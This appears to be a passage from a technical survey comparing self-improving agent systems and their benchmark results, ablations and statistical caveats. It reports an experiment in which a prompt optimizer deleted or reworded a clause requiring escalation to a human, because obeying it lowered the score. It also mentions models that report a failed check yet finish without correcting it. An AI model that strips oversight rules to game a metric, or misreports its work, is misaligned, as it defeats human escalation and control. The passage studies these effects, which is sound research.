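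Earlier results show a milder form of the problem. DGM's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to guide its search but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. In a larger experiment, HGM gained 8.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but 5.3 points on 207 tasks from a related set, after Wang and colleagues had removed every overlapping task.

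Selection by score can still produce broad gains. The DGM agent that evolved on SWE-bench in 2025 scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from the starting agent's 14.2%. The starting agent had a weak model and a crude editor, and a better editor helps with almost any coding task. Once such general faults are fixed, the remaining ones may be more specific to the tasks in the search. Results with stronger models on Polyglot fit this explanation. The best agent from the Polyglot search improved on the starting agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

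Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared a different harness-editing system with repeated attempts on 89 command-line tasks, using three models. With the starting harness, the models solved an average of 67.6% of tasks on the first attempt. After five rounds of evolution guided by test results on the same tasks, they solved 69.7%. Five independent attempts with the original harness, keeping any that passed the tests, solved 82.0%. Part of that gap comes from counting five attempts instead of one, but when the evolved system also got credit for any success in five attempts, it still solved only 79.0%. The evolved harnesses also helped little on tasks that weren't used to evolve them.

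Repetition also has a drawback, since every new task needs its own tests and five attempts. An improved harness could be reused without this extra work, if the improvement carried over. And when the agent has to master one long task, adapting narrowly to that task is the goal. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, editing the harness separately for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%.

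### Which constraints helped

ELITE gives an agent wide freedom over what it writes into its code, but the writing takes place within a fixed procedure. Ren and colleagues removed or replaced parts of that procedure, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. They ran most variants only once.

| Variant | Runs | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 3 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% |
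| No validity checks | 3 | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
| No structured proposals | 1 | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| Keep the highest-scoring child | 1 | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Let a model choose one child | 1 | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Build all seven proposals together | 1 | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% |
| One proposal per generation | 1 | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 69.9% |

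The validity checks made by far the largest difference, and three runs support that result. The checks test only whether the program still works, not how well the agent codes. Without them, the final agent was almost 11 points worse on average than the starting agent. The errors probably did so much harm because a damaged agent has to use its own damaged tools to make the next edit.

They also made mistakes. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first check rejected 7 of 48 children, and 6 of the 7 rejections were false alarms. Such mistakes do little harm when several other children from the same parent remain available.

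Dropping the structured proposals left the score on SWE-bench Pro almost unchanged but lowered the scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The pattern was similar in a variant where all seven children attempted 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in every generation and the highest scorer became the next parent. The final agent had the best SWE-bench Pro score in the table but scored lower than full ELITE on the other two benchmarks. This is consistent with overfitting, but the gap on SWE-bench Verified is less than two tasks and the variant ran once. The gap on Polyglot, about four tasks, is harder to attribute to chance.

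Ren and colleagues may have chosen seven children after seeing the test results. They also tried three, five and nine, and seven had the best average across the three test sets. If they did choose it that way, ELITE's transfer scores are also slightly inflated.

One run also shows how risky a single edit can be. In the first generation that produced an accepted descendant, six of the seven children solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the seventh solved two of the 60 tasks (3.3%). The merged descendant solved 81.7%, which was higher than the scores of five of its seven sources and slightly lower than the best.

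That first merge supplied most of the run's improvement. The next four accepted versions added only a net 5 points, bringing the score to 86.7%, and two of them lowered it. Since six edits had each gained at least 16 points, the starting agent must have had many easily fixed faults. A more demanding test began with mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted version gained under 2 points on SWE-bench Pro, but by the sixth the score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3%. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. This test ran only once, but it suggests that the method can improve a harness that people have already worked on.

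### Why free code editing can work

An agent can succeed at freely editing its own code because it can run each new version, discard it if it breaks, and go back to another. The ELITE checks run each version and discard broken ones for a few dollars. They are less effective at catching faults that leave the program running. For example, a coding agent that no longer runs a project's tests before finishing a task would still compile, reply to every tool call and pass both scripts. Catching this fault requires trying the agent on real tasks, which should resemble its future work.

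Someone with a large and representative set of tasks can reasonably run a search like HGM's, but should hold some tasks out for a final check. If the tasks are few or unlike the eventual work, it is probably better to run a search like ELITE's, which doesn't use them, and save them for the final check.

The evidence on archives is mixed. DGM and the hyperagents made little progress without one, and the hyperagents' typical score on paper review stayed at 0%. ELITE improved without an archive. Its seven children per generation may partly substitute for one, because if one idea fails, six others from the same parent remain, though only for that generation. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, ELITE twice accepted a version that turned out worse than its parent and had no way to go back. They suggest adding an archive so that the search can return to an earlier agent and try another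 path.

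## Confining changes to a state machine

Checks for broken code rarely catch bad edits to the prompts of a web research agent, because these edits seldom make it crash. One response is to limit each edit to a single part of the agent, so that a developer can see which part changed. A finite state machine makes this possible by dividing the agent's work into states, such as searching, reading and checking, with rules that determine which state comes next.

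In *EvoFSM*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a self-improving research agent that confines its changes to a state machine. They argue that free-form rewriting may cause an agent to lose its core instructions or damage parts that already worked.

### How EvoFSM edits itself

An EvoFSM agent has four components, M = ⟨S, T, I, C⟩:

- S is the set of states. At the start it includes breaking down the problem, searching and browsing.
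- T is the transition function, T: S × H → S. It takes the current state and the history of the run so far, H, and returns the next state.
- I is the set of instructions, one prompt for each state.
- C is the critic, which compares the final answer with the question.

Nothing in the machine changes while the agent works on a question. When it finishes, the critic looks for faults such as missing figures or inconsistent reasoning. If it finds one, the system edits the machine and tries again. Each edit has the form M(t+1) = M(t) ⊕ op, where op is one of four atomic operations:

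- Add a state, such as a verification step.
- Delete a state that contributes little.
- Modify a transition, for instance to return to searching when the evidence is thin.
- Revise an instruction, for instance to make the browsing state prefer PDFs to news stories.

The first three change the order of work, and the last changes how one state operates. Zhang and colleagues limited the loop to three rounds and the machine to ten states.

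These operations limit where the agent can make an edit more than what the edit can do. A revised instruction can contain any text, so the agent can still rewrite freely within a state. A series of small edits can also produce a large change. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) uses a similar short list of edits on graphs without loops, and proves that they can turn a simple chain of steps into any such graph without redundant links, given a suitable starting order. Much of the confinement in EvoFSM therefore comes from its caps on rounds and states.

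The system also keeps an experience pool so that it can reuse an edited machine on later questions. After each question, another model call judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the pool stores the final machine, the reasons for the changes, and a numerical summary of the question for finding similar ones later. The pool also stores records of failures. For a new question, the system retrieves the most similar records. It takes its starting machine from past successes and uses past failures as warnings about transitions or tools that did not help.

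### Breaking a search loop

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent must find which environmental impacts of the Three Gorges Dam appear in reports from 2023. It queries "Three Gorges Dam environmental impact 2023" in the search state, reads general Wikipedia pages in the browsing state, and then returns to the search state. It repeats this cycle until it runs out of time.

The critic concludes that the attempt failed because nothing in the machine checks a document's date. The system adds a verifier state, so the route becomes search, browse, verify, synthesize. On the next attempt, the verifier detects that the documents date from 2020 and changes the query to "Three Gorges Dam annual report 2023 pdf". The search state then finds the 2023 report, and the agent extracts the figures.

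The loop arose inside a state machine, so explicit states alone do not prevent loops. If no 2023 report existed, the verifier could keep sending the agent back to search unless a transition rule counted the attempts. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixing such a loop usually requires a new state rather than a changed prompt, but the example includes no attempt to fix it by revising the search instruction.

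In another example, revising an instruction was enough. The agent had to compare the batteries of three electric cars, but its browsing state left the numbers out of its summary. The system added a line instructing that state to copy exact values with their units. A question about the EU's AI Act needed both kinds of edit: a verifier that recognized official legal text and a search instruction that asked for specific articles.

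Zhang and colleagues describe such edits as local, interpretable and reversible. They are easier to read than a replacement prompt, since a developer can see where to look from a log entry such as "added verifier". But the log isn't enough to reverse them. *EvoUndo* (2026) points out that an edit can overwrite information, so undoing it requires a record made beforehand. Deleting a state, for example, also deletes its instruction. The simplest safeguard is to save the whole machine before each edit.

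A local edit can still affect the rest of the machine, and such effects can build up unnoticed. In *HarnessX* (2026), five similar edits each passed their test, but the sixth led to a 14% drop in performance.

### Results on research questions

Zhang and colleagues tested EvoFSM with five models on five sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They compared it with three other methods. Standard RAG searches once and adds the top ten documents to the prompt. Agentic RAG lets the model search repeatedly. Search-o1 also condenses the retrieved pages before reasoning about them. The hardest set was xbench-DeepSearch, a collection of Chinese-language research questions.

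| Model | Best other method on DeepSearch | EvoFSM on DeepSearch | Sets where another method beat EvoFSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 45% | Bamboogle (87.2% to 82.4%) |
| Claude 4 | 53% | 58% | None |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 28% | 2WikiMultihopQA (85.2% to 75.6%), Bamboogle (84.0% to 80.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 51% | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 32% | Bamboogle (84.0% to 81.6%) |

EvoFSM had the best score in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and test set. Three of the four exceptions were on Bamboogle, where a single search already scored between 74% and 84%, so additional states could help less. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the largest loss, 9.6 points with Llama-3-70B on 2WikiMultihopQA. They do say that general-purpose models may struggle with the logic of a complex state machine, and Llama-3-70B is one of the weaker models tested. Much stronger models have since replaced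 all five models in the tests.

EvoFSM also beat Reflexion and plain ReAct (a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting) on ALFWorld and WebShop, though it took slightly more steps than ReAct. With GPT-4o on DeepSearch, accuracy rose by 16 points as Zhang and colleagues allowed more rounds of editing, while on Bamboogle it levelled off after three rounds. Some of that gain may come from the agent getting another try at the question in each round.

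None of these rival systems freely rewrites its own prompts or code. The evidence that structured edits beat free-form ones comes from a separate experiment.

### The comparison with free-form evolution

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of EvoFSM and ran each variant with DeepSeek-V3. The static variant kept a hand-designed machine with three states (searching, browsing and analysis) but had neither the editing loop nor the memory. The free-form variant could rewrite its prompts but had no state graph. The last variant was plain ReAct.

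| Variant | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EvoFSM | 80.4% | 88.8% | 54.2% | 89.6% | 51.0% | 72.8% |
| Free-form evolution, no state graph | 77.0% | 83.8% | 50.2% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 67.9% |
| Static state machine | 77.8% | 82.4% | 50.8% | 85.6% | 36.0% | 66.5% |
| Plain ReAct | 76.6% | 84.0% | 48.4% | 82.4% | 34.0% | 65.1% |

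The 9-point gap on DeepSearch between full EvoFSM and free-form evolution looks large, but the test is small. xbench, which publishes it, lists two releases of 100 questions each. If those questions count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.070,

or 7 percentage points. The gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Both variants answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more decisive. If they disagreed on 17 questions or fewer, for example, the gap would pass the usual 5% test. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals.

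Full EvoFSM beat the free-form variant on all five test sets, by 3.2 to 9.0 points. Every reported score on 2WikiMultihopQA is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues used 500 questions. If so, the 5-point gap there is about 2.3 standard errors, which makes it better evidence than the larger gap on DeepSearch. The full system is probably better than this free-form variant, by about five points on average.

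Averaged over the five sets, the static machine alone beat ReAct by only 1.4 points and free-form evolution alone by only 2.8, while the full system beat it by 7.7. Zhang and colleagues report that ReAct had the lowest score throughout, but on 2WikiMultihopQA it beat both the static machine and free-form evolution. They also conclude that the state graph and self-improvement reinforce each other. On DeepSearch, the full system's gain over ReAct exceeds the sum of the gains from the two parts alone by 7 points, but the standard error of that figure is almost 10.

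Unlike the full system, the free-form variant can rewrite its prompts without restriction and has no state graph to guide it while it works. Either difference could explain its lower score. To isolate the effect of the editing rule, an experiment would give both variants a state machine, the same memory and the same number of attempts. One variant could replace the whole machine in a single edit, while the other could change it only through the four operations.

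Zhang and colleagues say that free-form evolution was unstable and tended to loop or lose track of the research goal. They give no measure of stability, such as the spread of scores over repeated runs or the number of loops or regressions. A lower average score could come from instability or from performance that is consistently a little worse.

### Enforcing the order of steps

In *HEXIS*, WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026) later measured how much it helps to have code control the order of steps. They used Claude Fable 5.1 to turn skill documents into state machines. In each state, a model or a tool does the work, and then ordinary code tests the result and selects the next state. This addresses a failure in which a model reports that a check has failed but finishes without making the required correction.

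To separate the effect of the machine's content from the effect of enforcing it, they also wrote the same machine out as a prompt, including every state, condition and stopping rule, and left the model to keep track of its own progress. All three versions ran on Qwen3.6-flash.

| Test set | Tasks | Original skill | Machine as a prompt | Machine run by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 57 | 45.6% | 63.2% | 75.4% |
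| Advanced mathematics | 121 | 44.6% | 33.9% | 76.9% |
| Data analysis | 51 | 78.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Long collections of web pages | 51 | 7.8% | 11.8% | 21.6% |
| Average | | 44.1% | 47.3% | 64.1% |

Rewriting the skill as a state machine added 3.2 points on average, and having code run the machine added another 16.8. Much of the second gain came from mathematics, but the average gain on the other three sets was still 8 points. If enforcing the machine in code matters this much, EvoFSM's free-form variant could easily have done worse because it lacked a state graph, regardless of the rule for edits.

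Code that controls the steps can also reduce token use, because each state reads only the inputs it needs instead of the whole history. With Qwen3.8-27B, HEXIS used 38% to 89% fewer tokens than an agent that read the original skill. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, however, HEXIS used more tokens on three of the four test sets.

HEXIS is stricter than EvoFSM about which edits to its machines it keeps. It learns from records of earlier attempts, adding states and connections for steps the machine lacks. A program then checks that every state can be reached and can lead to an end, that no route to a verified answer skips a required step, and that every loop has a counter with an exit. The edited machine must also reproduce the course of every record accepted so far. The finished machines had 12 to 17 states, more than EvoFSM's limit of ten.

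These checks cover the procedure but not the reasoning within it. In the mathematics machine, "verified" means only that the delivered file contains the answer the model chose, which may be wrong.

A program can enforce an agent's steps without restricting how the agent later edits them. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), a program controls when the model is called and stays fixed during each task. Afterwards, the agent may revise any part of the program, including its loops and conditions. *FlowBank* (2026) limits edits through a prompt, which says that a model may add, modify or delete steps in a workflow. The model returns Python code, so the limit depends on the model's compliance.

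### Earlier evidence from workflow search

The claim that limited edits work better than free code is older than EvoFSM. In their 2024 paper *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared their system with ADAS, the meta-agent search by Hu and colleagues. Both systems search for a workflow, a sequence of model calls joined by ordinary program logic. AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% over six tests with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 67.2% for those from ADAS and 72.8% for a single direct call to the model.

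AFlow also writes code, so this did not compare code with a graph. It imposed milder limits by fixing the model and the output format, supplying ready-made operations such as reviewing an answer or taking a vote, and usually making one change at a time. It also searched differently, testing each workflow five times, recording which changes had helped, and returning to promising earlier versions. The ready-made operations made little difference on a set of school mathematics problems, where AFlow scored 93.5% with them and 93.1% without.

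A re-test suggests that ADAS's search was part of its problem. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, kept the agents in free code and changed only which earlier designs the meta agent could see. When it saw all of them, as in ADAS, the best agent averaged 52.2% on four tests. The average was 55.9% when it saw only the seven starting designs, and 55.2% when it saw the seven best designs so far. Most of the difference came from one mathematics test. Showing the meta agent the whole archive may be counterproductive, even though an archive can preserve useful ideas, as it did in the original ADAS experiments.

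The size of AFlow's lead is also uncertain. *MermaidFlow* (2025) includes scores for both systems on four of the same tests, again with GPT-4o-mini running the workflows. AFlow leads ADAS by 5.0 points there, compared with 16.5 points on the same four tests in the original comparison. On one set of programming problems, ADAS scores 77.1% in *MermaidFlow* and 53.4% in *AFlow*. Because scores for the same method differ this much between papers, the original gap is weak evidence about how much freedom an agent should have.

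MermaidFlow tests restricted edits more closely. It represents a workflow as a graph in which every step has declared input and output types. The model can insert a step between two others only if the types match, and similar rules govern deletions and new connections. A program checks each proposed graph, and if the graph breaks a rule, the model generates another. More than 90% of the resulting workflows became working Python code, compared with about 50% when AFlow edited Python directly. The gain in final accuracy was much smaller, 80.8% against 78.7% on average. Both searches can discard code that fails to run, so invalid edits mostly waste effort. MermaidFlow also selected candidates differently, so even the 2-point gain may not come from restricting edits.

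Checked edits could help more when an agent builds a workflow step by step, because an early mistake affects everything after it. *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model make one edit per turn, then returns the reason for any failure and a suggested repair. But it also trains the editing model, so the results cannot show what the edit rules would achieve with fixed weights.

### When the critic is wrong

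EvoFSM has no answer key when it is in use, so it relies on the critic to find faults. If the critic misses a fault, the system makes no edit and may store the faulty machine as a success and reuse it for later questions. If the critic reports a fault that isn't there, the system may alter a machine that was working. Limiting the form of an edit prevents neither error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic can be wrong, and that their pool of past experience grows without limit, which may slow retrieval and bring back outdated strategies.

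An agent can rely less on a single judgment by waiting for several similar failures. *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) groups failed attempts by type, proposes an edit for the most common type, and tests it before keeping it. This would have delayed the repair in the Three Gorges example until other questions had failed for the same reason, and it could miss rare faults. An agent can also consult a person. In *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, the verification state can send a question to an engineer and wait for the reply.

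A builder can also test whether a new state is worth keeping. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes bypassing one stage, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the results. For the verifier in the Three Gorges example, the builder would run a few dozen dated questions with and without it. A verifier that helps with annual reports may only add computation when the question has no date.

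State machines suit work whose stages are known in advance, such as preparing a simulation or following a company procedure. They work less well when the agent cannot tell what kind of step it will need until it is partway through the task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier state-machine agents fix their states before a task begins, and proposes letting the machine grow during the task. EvoFSM can add a state only after an attempt has ended, which is workable for a web search but not for a task that takes a day or cannot be repeated.

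## Freezing parts of a prompt and limiting the size of edits

EvoFSM limits which part of an agent an edit can change. A designer can also limit changes to the text itself, either by freezing passages that must not change, such as a safety rule, or by capping the number of changes in one update. Both limits appear mostly in systems that use a critic to help edit prompts.

### Written feedback as a search signal

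In critic-guided editing, the critic writes advice on the agent's attempts, and a second model call, the proposer, turns the advice into an edit. *ToolGrad* (2025) writes this step as

p(t+1) = LLM(p(t), feedback),

where p(t) is the current prompt. If an agent's summary of an article omits the main finding, for example, the critic points this out, and the proposer adds an instruction to begin with the main finding. A bare score of zero would have told the proposer only that something was wrong.

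TextGrad, a method of this kind from 2024, treats such advice as a "textual gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradient used to adjust a network's weights during training. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) traces the term to ProTeGi, a prompt optimizer from 2023. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these methods often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. GEPA, from 2025, uses the language of evolution instead. A model reflects on records of attempts and writes new prompts, and the search keeps several prompts that do well on different examples.

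Advice based on one failure tends to be too specific, so later methods combine feedback from many attempts. Including successes also helps, because a critic shown only failures may recommend removing an instruction that most successful attempts relied on.

### A prompt made of blocks

Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, divide a prompt into named blocks. In their mathematics experiments there were five: role, objective, approach, examples and output format. The designer marks each block as editable or frozen. A prompt is then

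x = (v₁, …, v_m, π),

where v₁ to v_m are the current texts of the m blocks and π is their order. One edit either replaces the text of one block or changes the order.

Acharya and colleagues represent the possible prompts as points on a graph, with a line between any two that differ by one edit. A frozen block has only one permitted text, so no line leads to a prompt in which that text has changed. If five blocks in a fixed order had ten possible texts each, there would be 100,000 possible prompts. Freezing one block would leave 10,000, and any of these could be turned into any other in at most four edits. A program assembles the prompt from its blocks, so a frozen block stays the same whether or not the proposer follows instructions.

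The search keeps a small set of prompts, called a beam, and repeats five steps:

1. The agent attempts a batch of training examples with each prompt in the beam.
2. The critic lists what failed and what worked, and writes separate advice for each editable block. It also summarizes what to move away from, what to move toward and what to preserve.
3. The proposer writes several edited versions of each prompt.
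4. The system scores the new versions on a separate set of validation examples.
5. The old and new prompts compete for places in the next beam.

Suppose the beam has four places and each prompt produces three edited versions, for a total of 16 candidates counting the originals. The three highest scorers take the first three places. The fourth is reserved for a prompt with a different parent from those three, provided it reaches a minimum score, which in some of the experiments was 70% of the best score. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but on a much smaller scale, the reserved place keeps a second line of development going while the first is ahead.

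Each prompt keeps the validation score it received when it was new, so the highest-scoring prompt so far always stays in the beam, though its score can still be high by chance. Acharya and colleagues also bound the probability of accepting a worse version when a search re-measures the scores each time.

### What freezing can cost

A frozen block might have contained a useful improvement. Acharya and colleagues prove a limit on how much the search can lose this way. Let F be a prompt's expected score and x₀ the starting prompt. Then

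F(best prompt with all blocks editable) − F(best prompt with some blocks frozen) ≤ (1/γ) × Σᵢ gᵢ.

The sum runs over the frozen blocks, and gᵢ is the largest gain from rewriting block i alone in the starting prompt. The submodularity ratio γ describes how much changes can reinforce one another. When γ is 1, several changes made together gain no more than the sum of their separate gains. When it is 0.5, they can gain up to twice that sum. If two frozen blocks could have added 1 point and 2 points on their own, freezing both reduces the possible gain by at most 3 points when γ is 1 and at most 6 when γ is 0.5.

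The bound requires a fixed order of blocks and a γ above zero. It also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that rewriting a frozen block would not become more valuable after the other blocks had improved. This assumption could easily fail. For example, a better approach block might need a different output format before it helps at all.

Nobody can calculate the bound for a real prompt, because Acharya and colleagues have no way to estimate γ, and measuring each gᵢ would require trying the edits that freezing forbids. The bound also compares the best possible prompts, which a search may never find. It is still useful as a rule of thumb that freezing does little harm when the frozen text has little effect on the score. An output format that the scoring program requires is a good example, because changing it could only lower the score.

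### The contract experiment

Freezing matters most when breaking a rule raises the score. Acharya and colleagues studied this case by having Gemma-3-27B rate snippets of film reviews on a five-point scale under a "contract" of seven clauses. One clause told the model to escalate any snippet containing the word "film" or "movie" to a human instead of rating it. This clause applied to about 26% of the snippets.

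The score that guided the search counted only correct ratings, so every correct escalation earned zero. A perfect classifier could score 100% by ignoring the clause but at most 74% by obeying it. After the search, the researchers tested the chosen prompt with a second score, withheld from the search, that gave credit for correct escalations.

One experiment compared four versions of the same optimizer, running each three times. The first version froze the contract. The second kept the blocks but made all of them editable. The third treated the whole prompt as one editable text. The fourth left the contract editable but added an instruction not to edit it.

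| Contract | Candidate prompts with the clause changed or deleted | Score that guided the search | Score that counts the contract | Correct escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 of 456 | 49.3% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| Editable blocks | 330 of 336 | 59.8% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| One editable text | 328 of 372 | 59.4% | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Editable, with "do not edit" | 297 of 408 | 58.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |

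The editable versions gained about 10 points on the score that guided the search but lost about 17 on the score that counted the contract. The two columns come from different sets of examples, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. All the versions were about equally good at rating the other snippets, so nearly all of the 17-point loss came from missed escalations.

With editable blocks and no instruction against editing, the optimizer deleted the clause from 223 candidates. With the instruction, it never deleted the clause but reworded it in 73% of candidates, and the final prompts produced almost no escalations. None of the four versions altered the contract's other clauses, such as those on tool format and prompt injection, which did not lower the score when obeyed.

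The frozen escalation clause became less effective when the blocks around it changed. The model escalated 96.5% of the snippets it should have with the unoptimized prompt, but 66.8% with the frozen version, although the clause was identical in both. Acharya and colleagues did not identify which edits weakened the clause. The scoring made each correct escalation look like a failure to the critic, so the critic's advice for the editable blocks probably pushed the model toward always giving a rating.

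The figures also suggest that the original prompt would have produced a better agent than optimization did, even when the clause was frozen. At 96.5% compliance, the original prompt would match the frozen version's 58.5% if the model rated only 45% of the other snippets correctly. With the optimized prompts, the model rated about 55% of those snippets correctly, and in separate runs on the same task and model, the starting prompt scored 56.2%.

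The experiment covers one task and one model, and the researchers chose a clause that would conflict with the score, but the effect is far larger than the variation between runs. Anyone who freezes a rule should therefore also test whether the agent follows it after the surrounding text has changed, using examples that trigger the rule.

Some rules don't need to be in the prompt. A few lines of code could find the word "film" and escalate the snippet before the model sees it. For rules that need judgment, it is better to count compliance in the score. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight on each constraint as the search proceeds, so that the search cannot simply accept a fixed penalty for violating a constraint in exchange for task points. This method found prompts that met the constraints more reliably than other optimizers did, and it also improved task performance.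 It works only for measurable constraints, whereas freezing can protect the wording of a rule that has no test.

### What the critic and the beam add

Acharya and colleagues used a simpler search to measure the critic's effect on its own. The proposer wrote between 1 and 15 new versions of the starting prompt, and the system kept the best. Adding the critic's written advice raised accuracy on the sentiment task by 1.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the number of versions. The uncertainty ranges overlapped at every number tested, so the evidence for an effect is that accuracy rose each time. The advice seems to help a little, and generating more versions did not make up for leaving it out.

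The reserved place made a much larger difference in one experiment. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, a beam without a reserved place never scored above 0.21 in 13 steps. With one, two or three reserved places, the score passed 0.92 by the fourth step. A jump that large suggests that a single fault, perhaps in the answer format, was lowering every prompt's score and that only some sequences of edits fixed it. Each setting ran once, and the scores come from training batches, so they do not measure accuracy on new questions. On other tasks the reserved places had little or no effect, so they are probably best treated as a low-overhead precaution against a beam full of near-copies.

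On seven public test sets, SPLICE beat the best published result on four and came within half a point of it on the other three. Its largest lead was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where it scored 64.4% and GEPA scored 59.3%, a difference of about one and a half problems. Its lead on the sentiment task, 59.2% against 56.3% for the best rival with Gemma-3-27B, may come largely from a good starting prompt. In separate runs, that prompt scored 56.2% on the test examples before optimization and 56.3% after, although its score on the validation examples rose by 5.9 points.

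A builder can tell early whether more searching is likely to help by counting how many new prompts beat their parents. On the sentiment task, the share was 92% at the second step and between 8% and 17% by the fourth or fifth. The share also depended on the model that used the prompt. On graduate-level science questions, it was 71% at the second step with the strongest models and 21% with the smallest. On the same questions, the full search averaged 1.3 points more than picking the best of ten new prompts, a difference within the noise, and the simpler method used about 6% as many tokens.

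### A budget for edits

Freezing protects chosen passages, but the optimizer can still replace everything else at once. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the number of changes as it improves a single skill document. A separate optimizer model acts as critic and proposer.

In each update, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, usually 40. The optimizer sorts the attempts into failures and successes and reads them in groups of eight, looking for recurring patterns. It proposes edits for each group using four operations: append text at the end, insert text after a given line, replace a passage, or delete one. It then merges duplicates, prioritizes edits that correct failures, ranks the remaining edits, and applies only as many as the edit budget allows. By default the budget starts at four edits and falls to two over the run, so that larger changes come early and smaller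 refinements later. Training algorithms often reduce their step size in the same way.

Suppose the research agent from the library example fails 14 of 40 questions. Its skill contains instructions to search for the library's full name, trust the first result, use two independent sources for every date, and answer in a full sentence. After merging, the optimizer has six proposed edits but a budget of four.

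| Operation | Proposed edit | Evidence | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | After the line on searching: "If three searches give no date, try local newspapers." | 6 failures | Yes |
| Replace | Change "Answer in a full sentence" to "Answer with the year only" | 4 failures | Yes |
| Append | "Check that the date refers to this building." | 2 failures | Yes |
| Delete | "Trust the first result." | 1 failure | Yes |
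| Append | "Keep a list of the queries already tried." | Seen in many successes | No |
| Append | "For libraries in Ohio, check the county website." | 1 failure | No |

The system leaves out the fifth edit, which may be useful but reinforces something the agent already does, and the sixth, which applies to too few questions. It applies the other four to a copy of the skill and tests the copy on separate questions. If the agent answered 38 of 60 correctly with the old skill and answers 41 with the new one, the new skill replaces the old. If the new skill does no better, the old one stays, and the optimizer receives the rejected edits in later updates so that it can avoid repeating them.

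This update keeps the line about two sources, which the free-form repair in the earlier example lost. The budget did not guarantee this, because one of the four edits could have deleted the line. The budget also limits the number of edits, not their length, so a single append could add two pages. The four edits pass or fail together, so if the new skill scores worse, the test does not show which edit caused the drop.

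SkillOpt protects one marked section of the skill from ordinary updates. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, from the second pass on, the optimizer compares the agent's results on the same tasks with the previous and current skills, then writes longer-term guidance into this section. When Yang and colleagues removed the section along with the optimizer's notes on which edits had worked, the score on spreadsheet tasks fell from 77.5% to 55.0%. Removing only the notes left it at 75.7%, so the protected guidance seems to account for most of the loss. On the two other test sets in that comparison, removing both gave slightly higher scores than removing only the notes.

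### Do smaller edits work better?

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score over six test sets from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. Skills written by people averaged 73.7%, GEPA 73.4% and TextGrad 64.0%. Three of SkillOpt's six scores match the best results from trials of different settings rather than the defaults, so some of its lead may come from choosing settings after seeing the test scores. With the default settings, SkillOpt still beat every rival on those three sets.

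The methods in these comparisons also differ in how they collect evidence and test changes, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the edit budget. Yang and colleagues varied the budget separately on three test sets: SearchQA (trivia questions with search results), spreadsheet tasks, and LiveMathematicianBench (research-level mathematics questions). The last two rows come from a second comparison.

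| Edit budget | SearchQA | Spreadsheets | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 77.5% | 60.5% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 78.2% | 56.5% | 73.7% |
| 8 | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 78.2% | 65.3% | 76.8% |
| 4, second comparison | 87.1% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 75.3% |
| No limit, second comparison | 84.6% | 75.7% | 57.3% | 72.5% |

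The largest budget had the best average and the default budget of four had the worst of the five. These differences are probably noise, because the two rows with a budget of four appear to use the same settings but differ by 4.8 points on mathematics, more than the 2.8-point average gap between that budget and no limit. The table gives weak evidence for having some limit and none for keeping it small.

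Shrinking the budget over time did not help either. A constant budget averaged 76.7%, compared with 75.3% for the default gradual decline and 74.3% for a straight-line decline. The constant budget matched or beat the default on all three test sets, although Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* says that the default tends to do better.

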